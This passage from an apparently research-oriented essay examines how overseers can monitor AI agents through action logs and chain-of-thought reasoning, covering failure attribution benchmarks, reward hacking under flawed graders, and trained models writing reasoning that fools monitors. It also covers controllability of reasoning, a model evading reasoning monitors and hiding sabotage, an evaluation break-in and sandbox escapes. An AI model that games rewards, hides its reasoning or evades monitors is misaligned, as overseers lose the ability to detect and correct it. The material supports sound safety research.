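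An agent that never found the relevant code may fail the same test as one that found it but left out a requirement. The tool calls show which files each agent opened. For *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), reviewers examined 263 coding failures and labeled the earliest mistake that the evidence supported in each. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excluded 12 of 100 failed tool-use runs because the agent's behavior had not caused the failure.

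A log also records side effects that the agent's final message omits. The agent that added a diagram to a README might have deleted and restored another file, or sent the project's code to an outside service, without mentioning it.

### When an action is part of the result

An action is part of the output O if its effect appears in what the overseer inspects as the result. When the result is a patch, an edit that remains in the patch is part of O. Reading a file, running a command that fails, or deleting a file and restoring it leaves nothing in the patch, so these actions are intermediate states.

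What counts as an intermediate state depends on how the overseer defines the result. If the result is the patch, an email that the agent sent while working is an intermediate state, and the log may be the only evidence of it. If the result includes every lasting change the agent made to the world, it includes the email. The log then adds less information, but only because the result already includes more of what the log records. An overseer worried about harm should use the wider definition, because the email affects its recipient whether or not it appears in the patch.

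Even with the wider definition, the log adds the order of events and what the agent had read before each action. Both are needed to find where a run went wrong.

### The decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this search into a research problem called failure attribution. The task is to name the agent responsible for a failure and the step at which it made the decisive error. Let F(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run that results if someone replaces the mistaken action at step t with a correct one, keeps all earlier steps, and adjusts the later actions so that they are correct too. The mistake at step t is decisive if

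F(τ) = 1 and F(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0.

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is the answer.

Adjusting later actions matters when a run contains more than one mistake. Suppose the agents also add a museum visit at step 120, on a day when the museum is closed, and either mistake is enough to fail the plan. Without the adjustment, correcting only the lodging price at step 73 or only the museum visit would not save the plan. With the adjustment, correcting step 73 also fixes step 120, so step 73 is decisive. But taken literally, the rule would also pick out a mistake at step 10 that the agents had already repaired at step 12, because correcting it makes everything afterward correct. Zhang, Feng and colleagues avoid this by looking for the earliest decisive error that is still unrepaired when the run ends.

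In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent is supposed to catch an error but misses it, they blame that agent. In the trip example, their definition could put the decisive step at a check long after step 73. Both answers can help a developer, who might fix either the agent that recorded the price or the one that checked it.

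A judge model that reads the log and names the decisive step may lose points for defining that step differently. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) studied runs in which the agent left out something it should have done. When the researchers told a judge that the decisive step was the one where the agent gave up, its accuracy rose to 85% on one set of tasks and 31% on another, but always naming the last step was more accurate on both.

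### How often people and models find it

Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents for their data set, Who&When. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labeling the failures, or nearly half an hour per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers.

The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read the logs in three ways: all at once, step by step until it found a mistake, or by repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading everything at once was best for identifying the agent that made the mistake, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Reading step by step was best for finding the exact step, but was only 14.2% accurate. Some results were worse than guessing. On the shorter logs, when GPT-4o was given the correct answer to the task, reading everything at once found the step in 12.5% of cases, compared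 with 19.1% for a random choice. On logs of more than 90 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

The same judgments were more useful in aggregate. All three methods correctly identified which agent in one system made decisive errors most often, even though they were often wrong about single runs. That may be enough for a developer deciding which agent to improve.

Scores on Who&When have risen with newer models, though they vary with the method and setup. *DeFA* (2026) reports 22% to 27% for step-by-step reading with three models. Zhang, Feng and colleagues got 30% to 36% from five methods using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On their own benchmark, the same methods and model found only 3% to 13% of the exact steps.

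That benchmark, LongRCA Bench, has 1,140 failures from ordinary runs that average 156 steps, and half of the decisive errors occur at least 48 steps before the end. The best method identified the exact step in 24.1% of cases and came within five steps in 37.4%. It named the responsible agent in 51.1% of cases, but always naming the agent most often at fault in each kind of task would have scored 40.3%. The method first summarizes sections of the log to find suspicious steps, then retrieves their original text and earlier instructions that one agent gave another. This helps it judge whether an agent made the error itself or followed an instruction that already contained it.

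Human annotators also disagree about these runs. When two of them independently labeled the same run, they chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. Two experts reviewed the disagreements before the labels became final, so 40% is not a strict ceiling for a model. But 24% looks less poor given how often the annotators disagreed.

Missing context accounts for some of the errors. Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not the full input it received, and Chen and colleagues judged that this makes at least 21% of the failures impossible to attribute reliably. They collected 220 failures with the full inputs and details of each system's design. Given both, a judge that could search the log found the decisive step in 30% of cases. It found the step in 19% of cases without the inputs, and in 17% without the inputs or the design details. An overseer who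 saves an agent's calls and messages should therefore also save the full input the agent received before each one.

### Reading a log and rerunning it

The definition by Zhang, Yin and colleagues depends on what would have happened after a correction, but people and models usually apply it by reading what did happen. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that a label assigned this way can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. They want researchers to restore the agent and its environment to a point mid-run, change only the suspected part of the agent's history, and let the agent continue.

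Chen and colleagues tried something similar by rerunning the system from the steps their judge suspected. Accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more correct diagnoses out of 220 failures. The gain is small for a method that needs a working copy of the whole system. But the labels came from experts who had read the logs, so a rerun that exposed a mistaken label would have counted as an error.

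Reruns can also mislead if the restored environment differs from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 points in runs where tools failed at random, then restored each one five times. They used a fixed program instead of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment. The five copies always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when they failed 20% of the time. The saved files were identical, but they had not saved the position of the random number generator that decided which calls failed. Restoring that position removed every difference.

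Comparing copies with each other would have missed the problem, and so would comparing final grades, which were the same in every case. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend first rerunning the unedited history and measuring how often it matches the original. If an exact match is impossible, as it may be for a model that a company hosts, the researcher has to compare many reruns with and without the change.

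### Errors that researchers planted

Researchers can also know what caused a failure by introducing the error themselves. Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failures produced this way. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes attribution on the benchmark's single-agent runs as already "nearly saturated".

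Those high scores may not reflect an ability to trace errors. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 of these failures, from an agent that plays text games in a simulated home. The benchmark's makers had planted each error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step. The agent wrote reasoning up to that step and none afterward, so a rule that always picked the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Models trained on the labels scored at least as well, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps.

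Untrained judges, which did not rely on this shortcut, found far fewer planted errors when the agent's reasoning was removed from the log. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found between 56% and 59% with the reasoning and only 11% to 15% without it. This suggests that reasoning adds to a record of actions, but how strongly depends on where the planted errors appear. In one run, the agent's reasoning included a statement that a book was ready to be placed, although the agent had not found it. A classifier that looked at the words of one step at a time found every error from the reasoning alone and 21% from everything else. For a second agent in the same benchmark, it found 95% from the reasoning alone and 72% without the reasoning.

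Natural failures also differ from planted ones. In another benchmark, a word-based classifier found 66% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of planted errors and 55% of natural ones. The two kinds of error also came from different types of task, which may explain part of the gap. For debugging ordinary failures, benchmarks such as LongRCA Bench deserve more weight, even though their labels are less certain.

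### Reasoning as memory and as computation

Two studies from September and October 2026 changed the reasoning available to the agent itself. Neither tested a monitor, but both are relevant to whether a complete log of actions can replace reasoning.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, studied which old reasoning an agent could drop from its prompt to save money. In one experiment with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they deleted the agent's reasoning after it had written the relevant code to disk. Its score stayed at 0.7587, but it then wrote about two and a half times as much reasoning as before (3,222 units, presumably tokens, instead of 1,289). Wang and colleagues don't report how many runs these figures come from.

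Deleting reasoning partway through an office task lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.81 in one experiment and from 0.87 to 0.67 in another. Keeping only the latest reasoning avoided the loss. According to the researchers, old reasoning matters while it is the only place where the agent has stored a plan or conclusion, and matters less once the same information is in a file or a tool's response. Hiding an error message similarly led the agent to run another command and get the same error again in all nine cases, whereas with the message visible it went straight to editing the code.

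*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) uses a task in which the tool-call log always contains enough information to act correctly. The agent has to move unlocked log files to an archive without touching locked ones. After every second command, up to the sixth, a background job switches the lock on one file and reports which file, but not whether it is now locked. The agent can work this out from the file's starting state by counting the switches and accounting for any changes it made itself.

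With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file. With reasoning on, it did so in about 2%, even when the researchers deleted each turn's reasoning before the next turn. To find out why, they saved 400 points from such runs and varied the model's context when it chose the next command. The table gives the share of attempts that broke the rule.

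| What preceded the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 49% (21 of 43) | 40% (21 of 52) |
| As many dots as its own reasoning had tokens | 47% (27 of 58) | 40% (21 of 53) |
| Reasoning from another run | 82% (23 of 28) | 40% (10 of 25) |
| An accurate table of every file's lock and location | 32% (32 of 101) | 16% (20 of 128) |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% (3 of 52) | 4% (2 of 46) |

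The table of locks reduced violations per attempt, but the models also tried to move more files, so the total number of violations did not fall. They often moved a file that the table listed as locked. Listing the locks was apparently not enough, because the models still had to determine which commands the rule allowed.

The two results are compatible because the studies removed different things. Wang and colleagues deleted old reasoning but let the agent reason again, and it could recover what it needed from the code on disk, though it had to write more. Mouseli and Moayedi also prevented the agent from reasoning before its next command, and neither the log nor an accurate summary of it made up for the missing reasoning. Logged state therefore seems able to replace the memory that reasoning provides, but not the computation. This is an interpretation that combines results from different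 models and tasks, and neither study tested it directly.

Memory still helped somewhat in the file task. In episodes twice as long, keeping all earlier reasoning reduced Qwen3-8B's violations from 4.6% to 1.7%. But notes can go out of date. In 75 cases where a correct note described a file as unlocked and the background job then locked it, Qwen3-8B moved the file 31 times when it had its notes but could not reason, and 10 times without the notes.

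### What reasoning adds to a complete log

An overseer with the full log of the file task doesn't need the reasoning to find violations, because a short program can replay the switches and determine whether each file was locked when the agent moved it. The reasoning is more useful before the command runs. Mouseli and Moayedi showed a close connection between the reasoning and the command by giving Qwen3-8B reasoning written for a version of the history in which a locked file was unlocked. The model moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases, compared with none when it used reasoning written for the true history.

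The model's reasoning can also explain a violation that the action log only shows happened. When Qwen3-8B could reason and had its notes, it still moved 21 of the 75 newly locked files. In all 21 cases, the background job had also switched that file's lock earlier, and the model concluded in its reasoning that the file was unlocked. This suggested that the model was confusing the new announcement with an old one. The action log alone would have been equally consistent with the model knowing the file was locked and moving it anyway. The researchers then numbered the announcements and told the model that each was a separate event. In a fresh comparison, unsafe moves fell from 26 to 13.

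In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in was consistent with trying to steal the evaluation's answers, but also with trying to learn how its scorer worked. METR examined the agents' reasoning and communication as well as their actions, and reported in August that their main motive seemed to be understanding the scorer.

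## How training and model design change what the reasoning reveals

METR could work out why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because the agents had written about their motives. A different model, given the same task, could have taken the same actions and written nothing about them, or written something misleading.

Measures of monitorability therefore apply to a particular trained model. I(Y;Z|X) is an average over the reasoning and outputs that the model produces, so it changes when training changes the model. The agent in the earlier example followed its plans 90% of the time, so they gave 0.531 bits of information about whether its program hard-coded the answers. If further training made the agent write the honest plan every time, but it still hard-coded the answers half the time on the same task, the plan would give no information. The best possible accuracy from reading it would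 fall from 90% to 50%.

If training can remove this information, it might also preserve it. Anwar and colleagues tested both possibilities.

### Three tasks with a loophole

They trained small Qwen2.5 models on three kinds of task. Each had a flaw in its grading that a model could exploit.

The first was the coding environment built from MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, with two visible tests and one hidden test. Only the visible tests counted toward the reward. Before this training, the researchers showed the model a few examples of cheating on tests so that it would try both cheating and solving the problems properly.

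In the second, called BigMath, the grader accepted any negative number as well as the right answer to a math problem. The researchers kept only problems that another small model, Llama 3 8B, solved in at most 10% of 64 attempts, and they added hints about negative answers to the prompt.

The third task was to translate mathematical statements into Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. The grader checked only that the translation compiled, so a model could submit a trivial statement unrelated to the original. No simple program can tell whether a translation is faithful, so the researchers used a language model to judge that.

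A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model served as the monitor. It read the prompt and the reasoning, without the output, and decided whether the agent was cheating. Anwar and colleagues compared four rewards:

- the task grade alone;
- the task grade plus a bonus when the monitor saw no cheating;
- both of these plus a reward for reasoning that predicts the output;
- the task grade and the monitor's bonus plus a reward for reasoning that led the monitor to the correct verdict.

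The last of these requires the true label for every run, which an overseer usually lacks, so it serves as a reference for how well the others could do.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

The reward for predictive reasoning is an estimate of I(O;Z|X), the information the reasoning Z gives about the output O beyond what the input X gives. The estimate needs no labels. Raising it does not necessarily make a particular property easier to monitor, but Anwar and colleagues prove that if training adds information about the output to the reasoning and removes none, no property of the output becomes harder to monitor and at least one becomes easier. Real training may not meet that condition.

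Their training method already samples 16 chains of reasoning for each prompt, and the estimate reuses them. For an output oᵢ that followed the chain zᵢ, it is

Îᵢ = ln π(oᵢ|zᵢ,x) − ln[(1/16) Σₖ π(oᵢ|zₖ,x)],

where π is the probability that the model gives to the output and the sum runs over all 16 chains. The formula compares how probable the output is after its own chain with how probable it is after an average chain for the same prompt.

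If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of the other 15, the average is 0.2375 and the estimate is ln(0.8/0.2375), or 1.21 nats. If all 16 chains make the output equally probable, the estimate is zero even when the reasoning is sound, because knowing which chain the model wrote doesn't help predict the output. The estimate cannot exceed ln 16, or 2.77 nats, because the average includes the output's own chain. On average, the estimate understates the true mutual information.

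The researchers divide the estimate by the output's length so that the model can't get a higher reward just by writing longer answers, and they cap the resulting reward.

### Misleading reasoning without pressure on it

On the math and Lean tasks, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply when the model was training on the task grade alone, with no reward or penalty for its reasoning. The model wrote what looked like a real attempt, with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that exploited the loophole. Baker's group had seen concealed cheating after penalizing plans to cheat, but here it appeared without such a penalty. An overseer therefore can't assume that reasoning will stay informative just because nobody grades it.

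One likely reason is that a model can exploit these loopholes without reasoning about them. It can end any chain of reasoning with a negative number and get the same reward whether or not the text leads to that number.

Adding the monitor's bonus made the reasoning more misleading on all three tasks. The coding model cheated less for about the first 400 of its 1,500 training steps. Then it learned to write reasoning that the monitor accepted, and went back to cheating.

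When training added the reward for predictive reasoning, the coding model stopped cheating and the math model never cheated. On both tasks, the monitor's final accuracy was close to that of the reference that used true labels. The Lean model still cheated, but much less than under the first two rewards.

Anwar and colleagues also had GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, rate the coverage of the final models' reasoning from 0 to 4, using a method from Scott Emmons's group. Coverage is how fully the text sets out the steps that lead to the answer.

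| Reward | MBPP | BigMath | Lean 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task grade | 0.810 | 2.126 | 0.978 |
| Task grade and monitor's bonus | 1.665 | 3.267 | 0.965 |
| Task grade, monitor's bonus and predictive reasoning | 2.600 | 3.334 | 2.472 |

The middle row shows that such ratings can mislead. On MBPP and BigMath, the monitor's bonus raised coverage even though it made the monitor less accurate. Presumably, the models had learned to describe more fully an approach that their outputs did not follow. Legibility, which is how easily a person can follow the text, was at least 3.9 in every case, so it could not reveal the problem.

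The result on Lean is also weaker because the estimate of mutual information was barely related to the monitor's accuracy. With the monitor's bonus, the rank correlation between the two over the course of training was 0.93 on MBPP and 0.87 on BigMath, but −0.1 on Lean. This makes rewarding the estimate a less dependable way to protect monitoring on Lean, which matters because Lean is the task most like the work overseers need help with, where nobody can easily check the result.

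### Inflating the measure

A model might raise the estimate by writing its answer into its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues found no such copying in their main experiments, but small models may not have had the information needed to try it. They therefore trained the much larger GPT-OSS-120B for 500 steps on graduate-level science questions and discussed the reward in some versions of the prompt. In the "hinting" version, they stated that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable. In the "explicit" version, they described the estimator and how a model could exploit it.

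| Reward | Prompt | Chains with the answer at least twice | Openly exploiting the grader | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive reasoning | Standard | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.0509 |
| Predictive reasoning | Hinting | 55.1% | 0.9% | 0.0642 |
| Predictive reasoning | Explicit | 26.0% | 1.1% | 0.0578 |
| Task grade | Standard | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0389 |
| Task grade | Explicit | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0414 |

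Anwar and colleagues' conclusion that current models do not seem to exploit the measure is somewhat generous. A judge model counted a chain as openly exploiting the grader only if the exploitation looked deliberate, and a model can copy its answer without explaining why. With the hinting prompt, more than half of the chains contained repeated answers, and the estimate was 26% higher than with the standard prompt. The researchers did not test the hinting prompt with the task grade alone, so its wording may have caused some of the copying. They did run that test for the explicit prompt, and copying was 13 times as common with the reward for predictive reasoning as without it.

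Copying can raise the estimate only on questions where the model's answers vary. If all 16 chains lead to the same answer, stating that answer early doesn't raise the estimate, because the other chains predict it equally well.

Anwar and colleagues found a more serious weakness in a separate experiment on simple equations, where they rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for getting the right answer while the monitor predicted a wrong one. The model learned to leave out steps, and its accuracy fell from almost 100% to about 60%. They then added the reward for predictive reasoning in five further runs. In one, the model stopped misleading the monitor and wrote out nearly every step. In three, it still misled the monitor part of the time. In the fifth, the model drifted into text that the monitor could not interpret and became much worse at solving the equations.

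That fifth run had the highest estimate. The researchers calculate the estimate from the model's own probabilities, so training rewards any text that this model can use, even if no one else can read it. They suggest using another model's probabilities instead, such as the monitor's, but expect that to be harder to optimize.

### What ordinary training does

Few developers train models to mislead a monitor. OpenAI has given two reasons to expect reasoning to stay informative under ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. First, if training never penalizes a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model has no incentive to censor it. Second, training favors reasoning that helps the model reach a high-scoring answer. The second reason doesn't apply when a loophole makes the reasoning unnecessary, as in the math task with negative answers.

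*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) offers some support for OpenAI's expectation. It reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can make reasoning more monitorable, even though the reward does not include monitorability. The paper links the gain to a narrower, more predictable range of responses and to a network that relies more on the prompt as it writes. Medium-difficulty training problems produced larger gains than excessively hard ones, which produced almost none. Allowing longer texts during training could reduce the gain even when it improved performance.

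These findings may help reconcile OpenAI's view with the results on BigMath, where the researchers kept only problems that a small model could rarely solve. Useful reasoning benefits a model that can solve the problem, but otherwise the model can only exploit the loophole. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* also finds lower monitorability on harder test problems, which counts somewhat against the argument that difficult tasks force models to do more of their work in readable text.

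Penalizing bad outputs can make a model's reasoning less useful for monitoring, even if the program that grades the outputs never reads the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this can happen. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalize and write safe-looking reasoning as well. And because the model generates its output from its reasoning, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output also reinforces the reasoning that preceded it. The paper proposes a remedy for each, and together the remedies improved both monitorability and task performance compared with regular training.

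The amount of pressure also matters. OpenAI accidentally graded models' reasoning, which put direct pressure on it, but the Redwood Research reviewer judged that OpenAI's investigation removed 80% of the added concern about deploying the affected models.

### Controllability

These changes all come from training, but a model might also change its reasoning during a single run in response to being monitored. Controllability is a model's ability to shape its own reasoning on instruction. High controllability makes the reasoning less trustworthy as evidence, because the model could use the same ability to leave out anything incriminating.

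In March 2026, OpenAI researchers and others released CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that measures how well models follow instructions about their own reasoning. Each task combines an ordinary test question with an instruction such as to reason only in lowercase letters, to avoid certain keywords or to add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of chains of thought that comply. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that the frontier models in the study scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it.

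Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced that control, and reinforcement learning cut one small open model's control score by more than a factor of ten. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised their scores slightly.

OpenAI found the low scores reassuring but could not explain them. *The First Few Tokens Matter* offers a partial explanation that makes them less reassuring. Reasoning models have a very strong tendency to start the same way. Qwen3-32B gave "Okay" a probability of 99.89% as the first word of its reasoning, and an instruction about the form of the reasoning lowered that only to 99.40%. A model told to write in capitals would therefore fail at the first word. Intervening on the opening words and supplying an example raised average compliance by 34 percentage points in one model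 and 41 in another. A low score can therefore reflect a habit at the start of the reasoning, which is a weaker protection than a real inability to control the reasoning.

The intervention mainly helped models add or restyle text. Leaving information out seems to be a different skill, since across 12 models, those better at adding and restyling tended to be slightly worse at omitting (an average correlation of −0.29). Omission is the main concern for an overseer because it often went with lower monitorability, while the ability to add or restyle text more often went with higher monitorability. A single average over all the instructions can hide this difference.

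### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and published an unusually detailed account of how the model's reasoning had changed. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from the test suite by Guan and colleagues for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning, both with a monitor that read only the reasoning and with one that read everything. It scored higher than Sol with a monitor that read only the actions.

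Most of the decline came from Astra often writing little reasoning and sometimes none. On several tests, the gap largely closed when the researchers compared chains of thought of equal length. An overseer might therefore reverse some of the decline by having the model reason for longer.

The gap remained on two tests. In one, the prompt for a health question included the patient's own opinion. The opinion changed Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them. Longer reasoning does not help if the extra text also leaves out the influence. Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's, which is an improvement for anyone who reads only the answers.

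Other differences are less informative about the models. On a sabotage test, the action-only monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid the stolen figures clumsily, and OpenAI saw no sign that Astra was trying less hard to conceal them. On the impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code organization, while Sol wrote more openly about bypassing the limit. OpenAI attributes most of the gap between the models on short reasoning chains in these tasks to how the monitor distinguished these two kinds of description.

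GPT-5.6 Sol was itself the monitor, which could also favor Sol. But OpenAI found that the gap narrows with length, which suggests that this is at most part of the explanation.

The change in controllability was larger. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied with the instruction about its reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Length matters because shorter chains are easier to control and Astra writes shorter ones. These figures are therefore not comparable with the 15.4% from March, which covers chains of all lengths. The increase appeared with all eight types of instruction, including avoiding keywords, so a better ability to produce unusual formatting does not fully explain it.

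In one example, the models were asked which official people had called the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. In its reasoning, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near the window, then gave the right answer. GPT-5.5 Thinking and Sol named their answers in their reasoning.

### Tests that tell the model to evade

OpenAI also tested whether Astra could avoid detection when instructed to. It could deliberately underperform on evaluations without triggering monitors that were checking for this. In tests that combined a coding job with a hidden sabotage task, it evaded reasoning-only monitors substantially better than Sol did.

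Monitors that also read the actions did much better on the sabotage tests. When a monitor tuned to catch as much as possible read the whole record, evasion almost never succeeded. OpenAI's production system, which has to identify cases urgent enough to page its security team, sometimes gave the sabotage a lower priority. The log of actions made up for much of what the reasoning no longer revealed, at least for sabotage that requires visible steps. It would help less with deliberate underperformance, because a wrong answer looks much the same whether or not it is deliberate.

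OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cautions that the evidence comes largely from tests that tell Astra to evade monitoring. These tests measure its ability to do so, but not how often it would do so unprompted. The caution applies less to the decline on the standard suite, where the researchers did not encourage evasion. OpenAI also saw some cases in which Astra tried to evade a monitor merely because it knew one was present.

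OpenAI weighs these results against evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior and Sol received 73. But the flags came from a monitor that judged the models' reasoning, so a model could also receive fewer flags if it wrote less about its misbehavior. Tests that score the models' actions avoid this problem. On very difficult hacking tasks where OpenAI had planted a forbidden shortcut, Sol made a substantial attempt to exploit the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did.

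### What might have changed the reasoning

A model's design can affect how much of its reasoning appears in its text. One reason for confidence in monitoring, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026), is that standard designs can't carry out long sequences of reasoning without writing them down. A recurrent design could weaken that limit by passing hidden states through the same layers several times before the model writes a token. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes a change meant to have the opposite effect, teaching a model to stop its computation at an early layer when the next token is easy to predict. With less computation available inside the network, more of the reasoning should have to appear in the text.

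OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture do not account for the rise in controllability in Astra. That leaves open whether a design change contributed to the shorter reasoning or to what Astra can do without reasoning. OpenAI is also fairly confident that Astra's training put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning.

Reinforcement learning remains a possible cause, since Astra's controllability rose during it. In the March study, the same kind of training reduced controllability in a small open model, so it evidently doesn't change controllability in the same direction in every model. The details of the training must matter, but OpenAI has not identified which ones.

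Controllability rose together with Astra's ability to work without written reasoning, which may be the most informative clue to why it rose. According to the system card, AISI's tests suggest that the length of task Astra can manage this way, measured by how long it would take a person, may have grown about tenfold. A model that can answer without written reasoning can write whatever the instruction demands, as Astra did with the sunlit desk. This would also explain why OpenAI found no sign of Astra hiding necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, since the model seemed unable to disguise its reasoning when a task required it. The rise in controllability and the ability to work without written reasoning may instead share some other cause, and OpenAI is still investigating.

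If that explanation is right, the necessity argument still holds for Astra, but it covers fewer harmful tasks than it did for earlier models, because Astra can do more of them without written reasoning.

OpenAI's two measures test the danger only indirectly. CoT-Control measures whether a model obeys a user's harmless request about its reasoning. OpenAI's researchers would ideally test a model that had developed bad goals and a motive to hide them on its own. The monitorability suite depends on which behaviors researchers thought to include and how well one particular monitor reads the results. A model could therefore get worse on both measures without trying to deceive anyone, or do well on both while concealing something neither covers.

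## When monitoring is worth its cost

OpenAI monitors all the tool-using work that Astra does for outside customers, at what it calls a "significant compute cost", even though Astra's reasoning is less revealing than its predecessor's. Monitoring is worth this cost only if the records, however informative, can lead an overseer to do something different, such as stopping a run or sending it to a reviewer.

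### A record that can change a decision

In an invented example, an agent causes harm in 1% of its runs. Each harmful run costs 1,000, while a human review costs 5 and always prevents the harm. Reviewing every run therefore reduces the expected cost from 10 per run to 5.

A monitor that reads only the output catches 80% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. If people review only the flagged runs, they review 5.75% of all runs, which costs 0.29 per run when averaged over all runs. The harm that the monitor misses costs another 2 per run, for a total of 2.29. If the monitor also reads the intermediate record, it catches 90% of the harmful runs with the same rate of false alarms, and the total falls to 1.29. The record is therefore worth about 1 per run, and an overseer should do without it if storing and reading it would cost 2 per run.

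The table gives the total cost per run, leaving out the cost of the monitor, for three sizes of harm.

| What people review | Harm costs 10 | Harm costs 1,000 | Harm costs 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 10 | 50 |
| Everything | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Runs flagged from the output | 0.31 | 2.29 | 10.29 |
| Runs flagged from the output and the record | 0.30 | 1.29 | 5.29 |

If harm costs only 10, no flag justifies a review. Even with the record, a flagged run has a 15% chance of being harmful, so a review that costs 5 prevents an expected loss of only 1.54. The cheapest policy is to review nothing, so the record has no value, although it contains as much information as before.

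The record is also worth nothing if harm costs 5,000. Even an unflagged run then carries an expected loss of more than 5, so the overseer should review every run, whether or not the monitor flags it. In this example, the record is worth most, about 2.35 per run, when harm costs roughly 2,400. A monitor that gave graded scores instead of a flag would be useful over a wider range of harm costs, because the overseer could adjust the threshold for review.

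In general, let d be the overseer's decision and C(d,Y) its cost when the target property is Y. For someone who already has the output O, the value of the record Z is

E[min E[C(d,Y)|O]] − E[min E[C(d,Y)|O,Z]],

where each minimum is over the possible decisions. If Z does not change the probability of Y, the two terms are equal. They are also equal if Z changes the probability but never by enough to change the best decision.

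The overseer can tolerate fewer extra false alarms when reviews cost more. If a review costs 5 and harm costs 1,000, reading the record could raise the false alarm rate from 5% to about 25% before the gain disappeared. If a review costs 50, a rise of about two percentage points would cancel the gain. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests using measurements of monitors' performance to decide how much and what kind of monitoring a powerful agent needs. That decision also requires estimates of how often harm occurs and how much it costs, which are harder to get.

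The value of the record also depends on how well the overseer would do without it. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, AISI had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what an agent can do, while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The Mythos version tested lacked its usual safeguards, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try.

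If the output monitor in the example caught only 55% of harmful runs, the cost would rise to 4.78 per run. A record that restored detection to 90% would then be worth about 3.5 instead of 1. But AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, so written reasoning may become less informative just as overseers need it more.

### Reading a plan before the act

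The example assumes that a review comes early enough to prevent the harm, as it does when someone checks a patch before adding it to a product. If the agent deletes a customer's data during the run, a check of the final result may identify every deletion, but too late to prevent any, so the expected loss is still 10 per run.

A much less accurate monitor can do better by reading the agent's plan before the command runs. If it catches 60% of the harmful runs and its false alarm rate is again 5%, the total cost falls to 4.28 per run. Once the overseer can see the result, the plan adds no information about whether the agent deleted the data (I(Y;Z|X,O) = 0), but by then it is too late to stop the command.

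Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that monitoring a model's reasoning is useful because someone can intervene before the model acts on a worrying intention it has written down. Taylor and colleagues likewise describe blocking harmful actions as a core use of monitors. Monitoring tool calls can also block harmful actions if the system holds each call until a monitor approves it. In such a system, the reasoning is most useful when it reveals a plan several steps ahead, or when a command looks harmless without its context.

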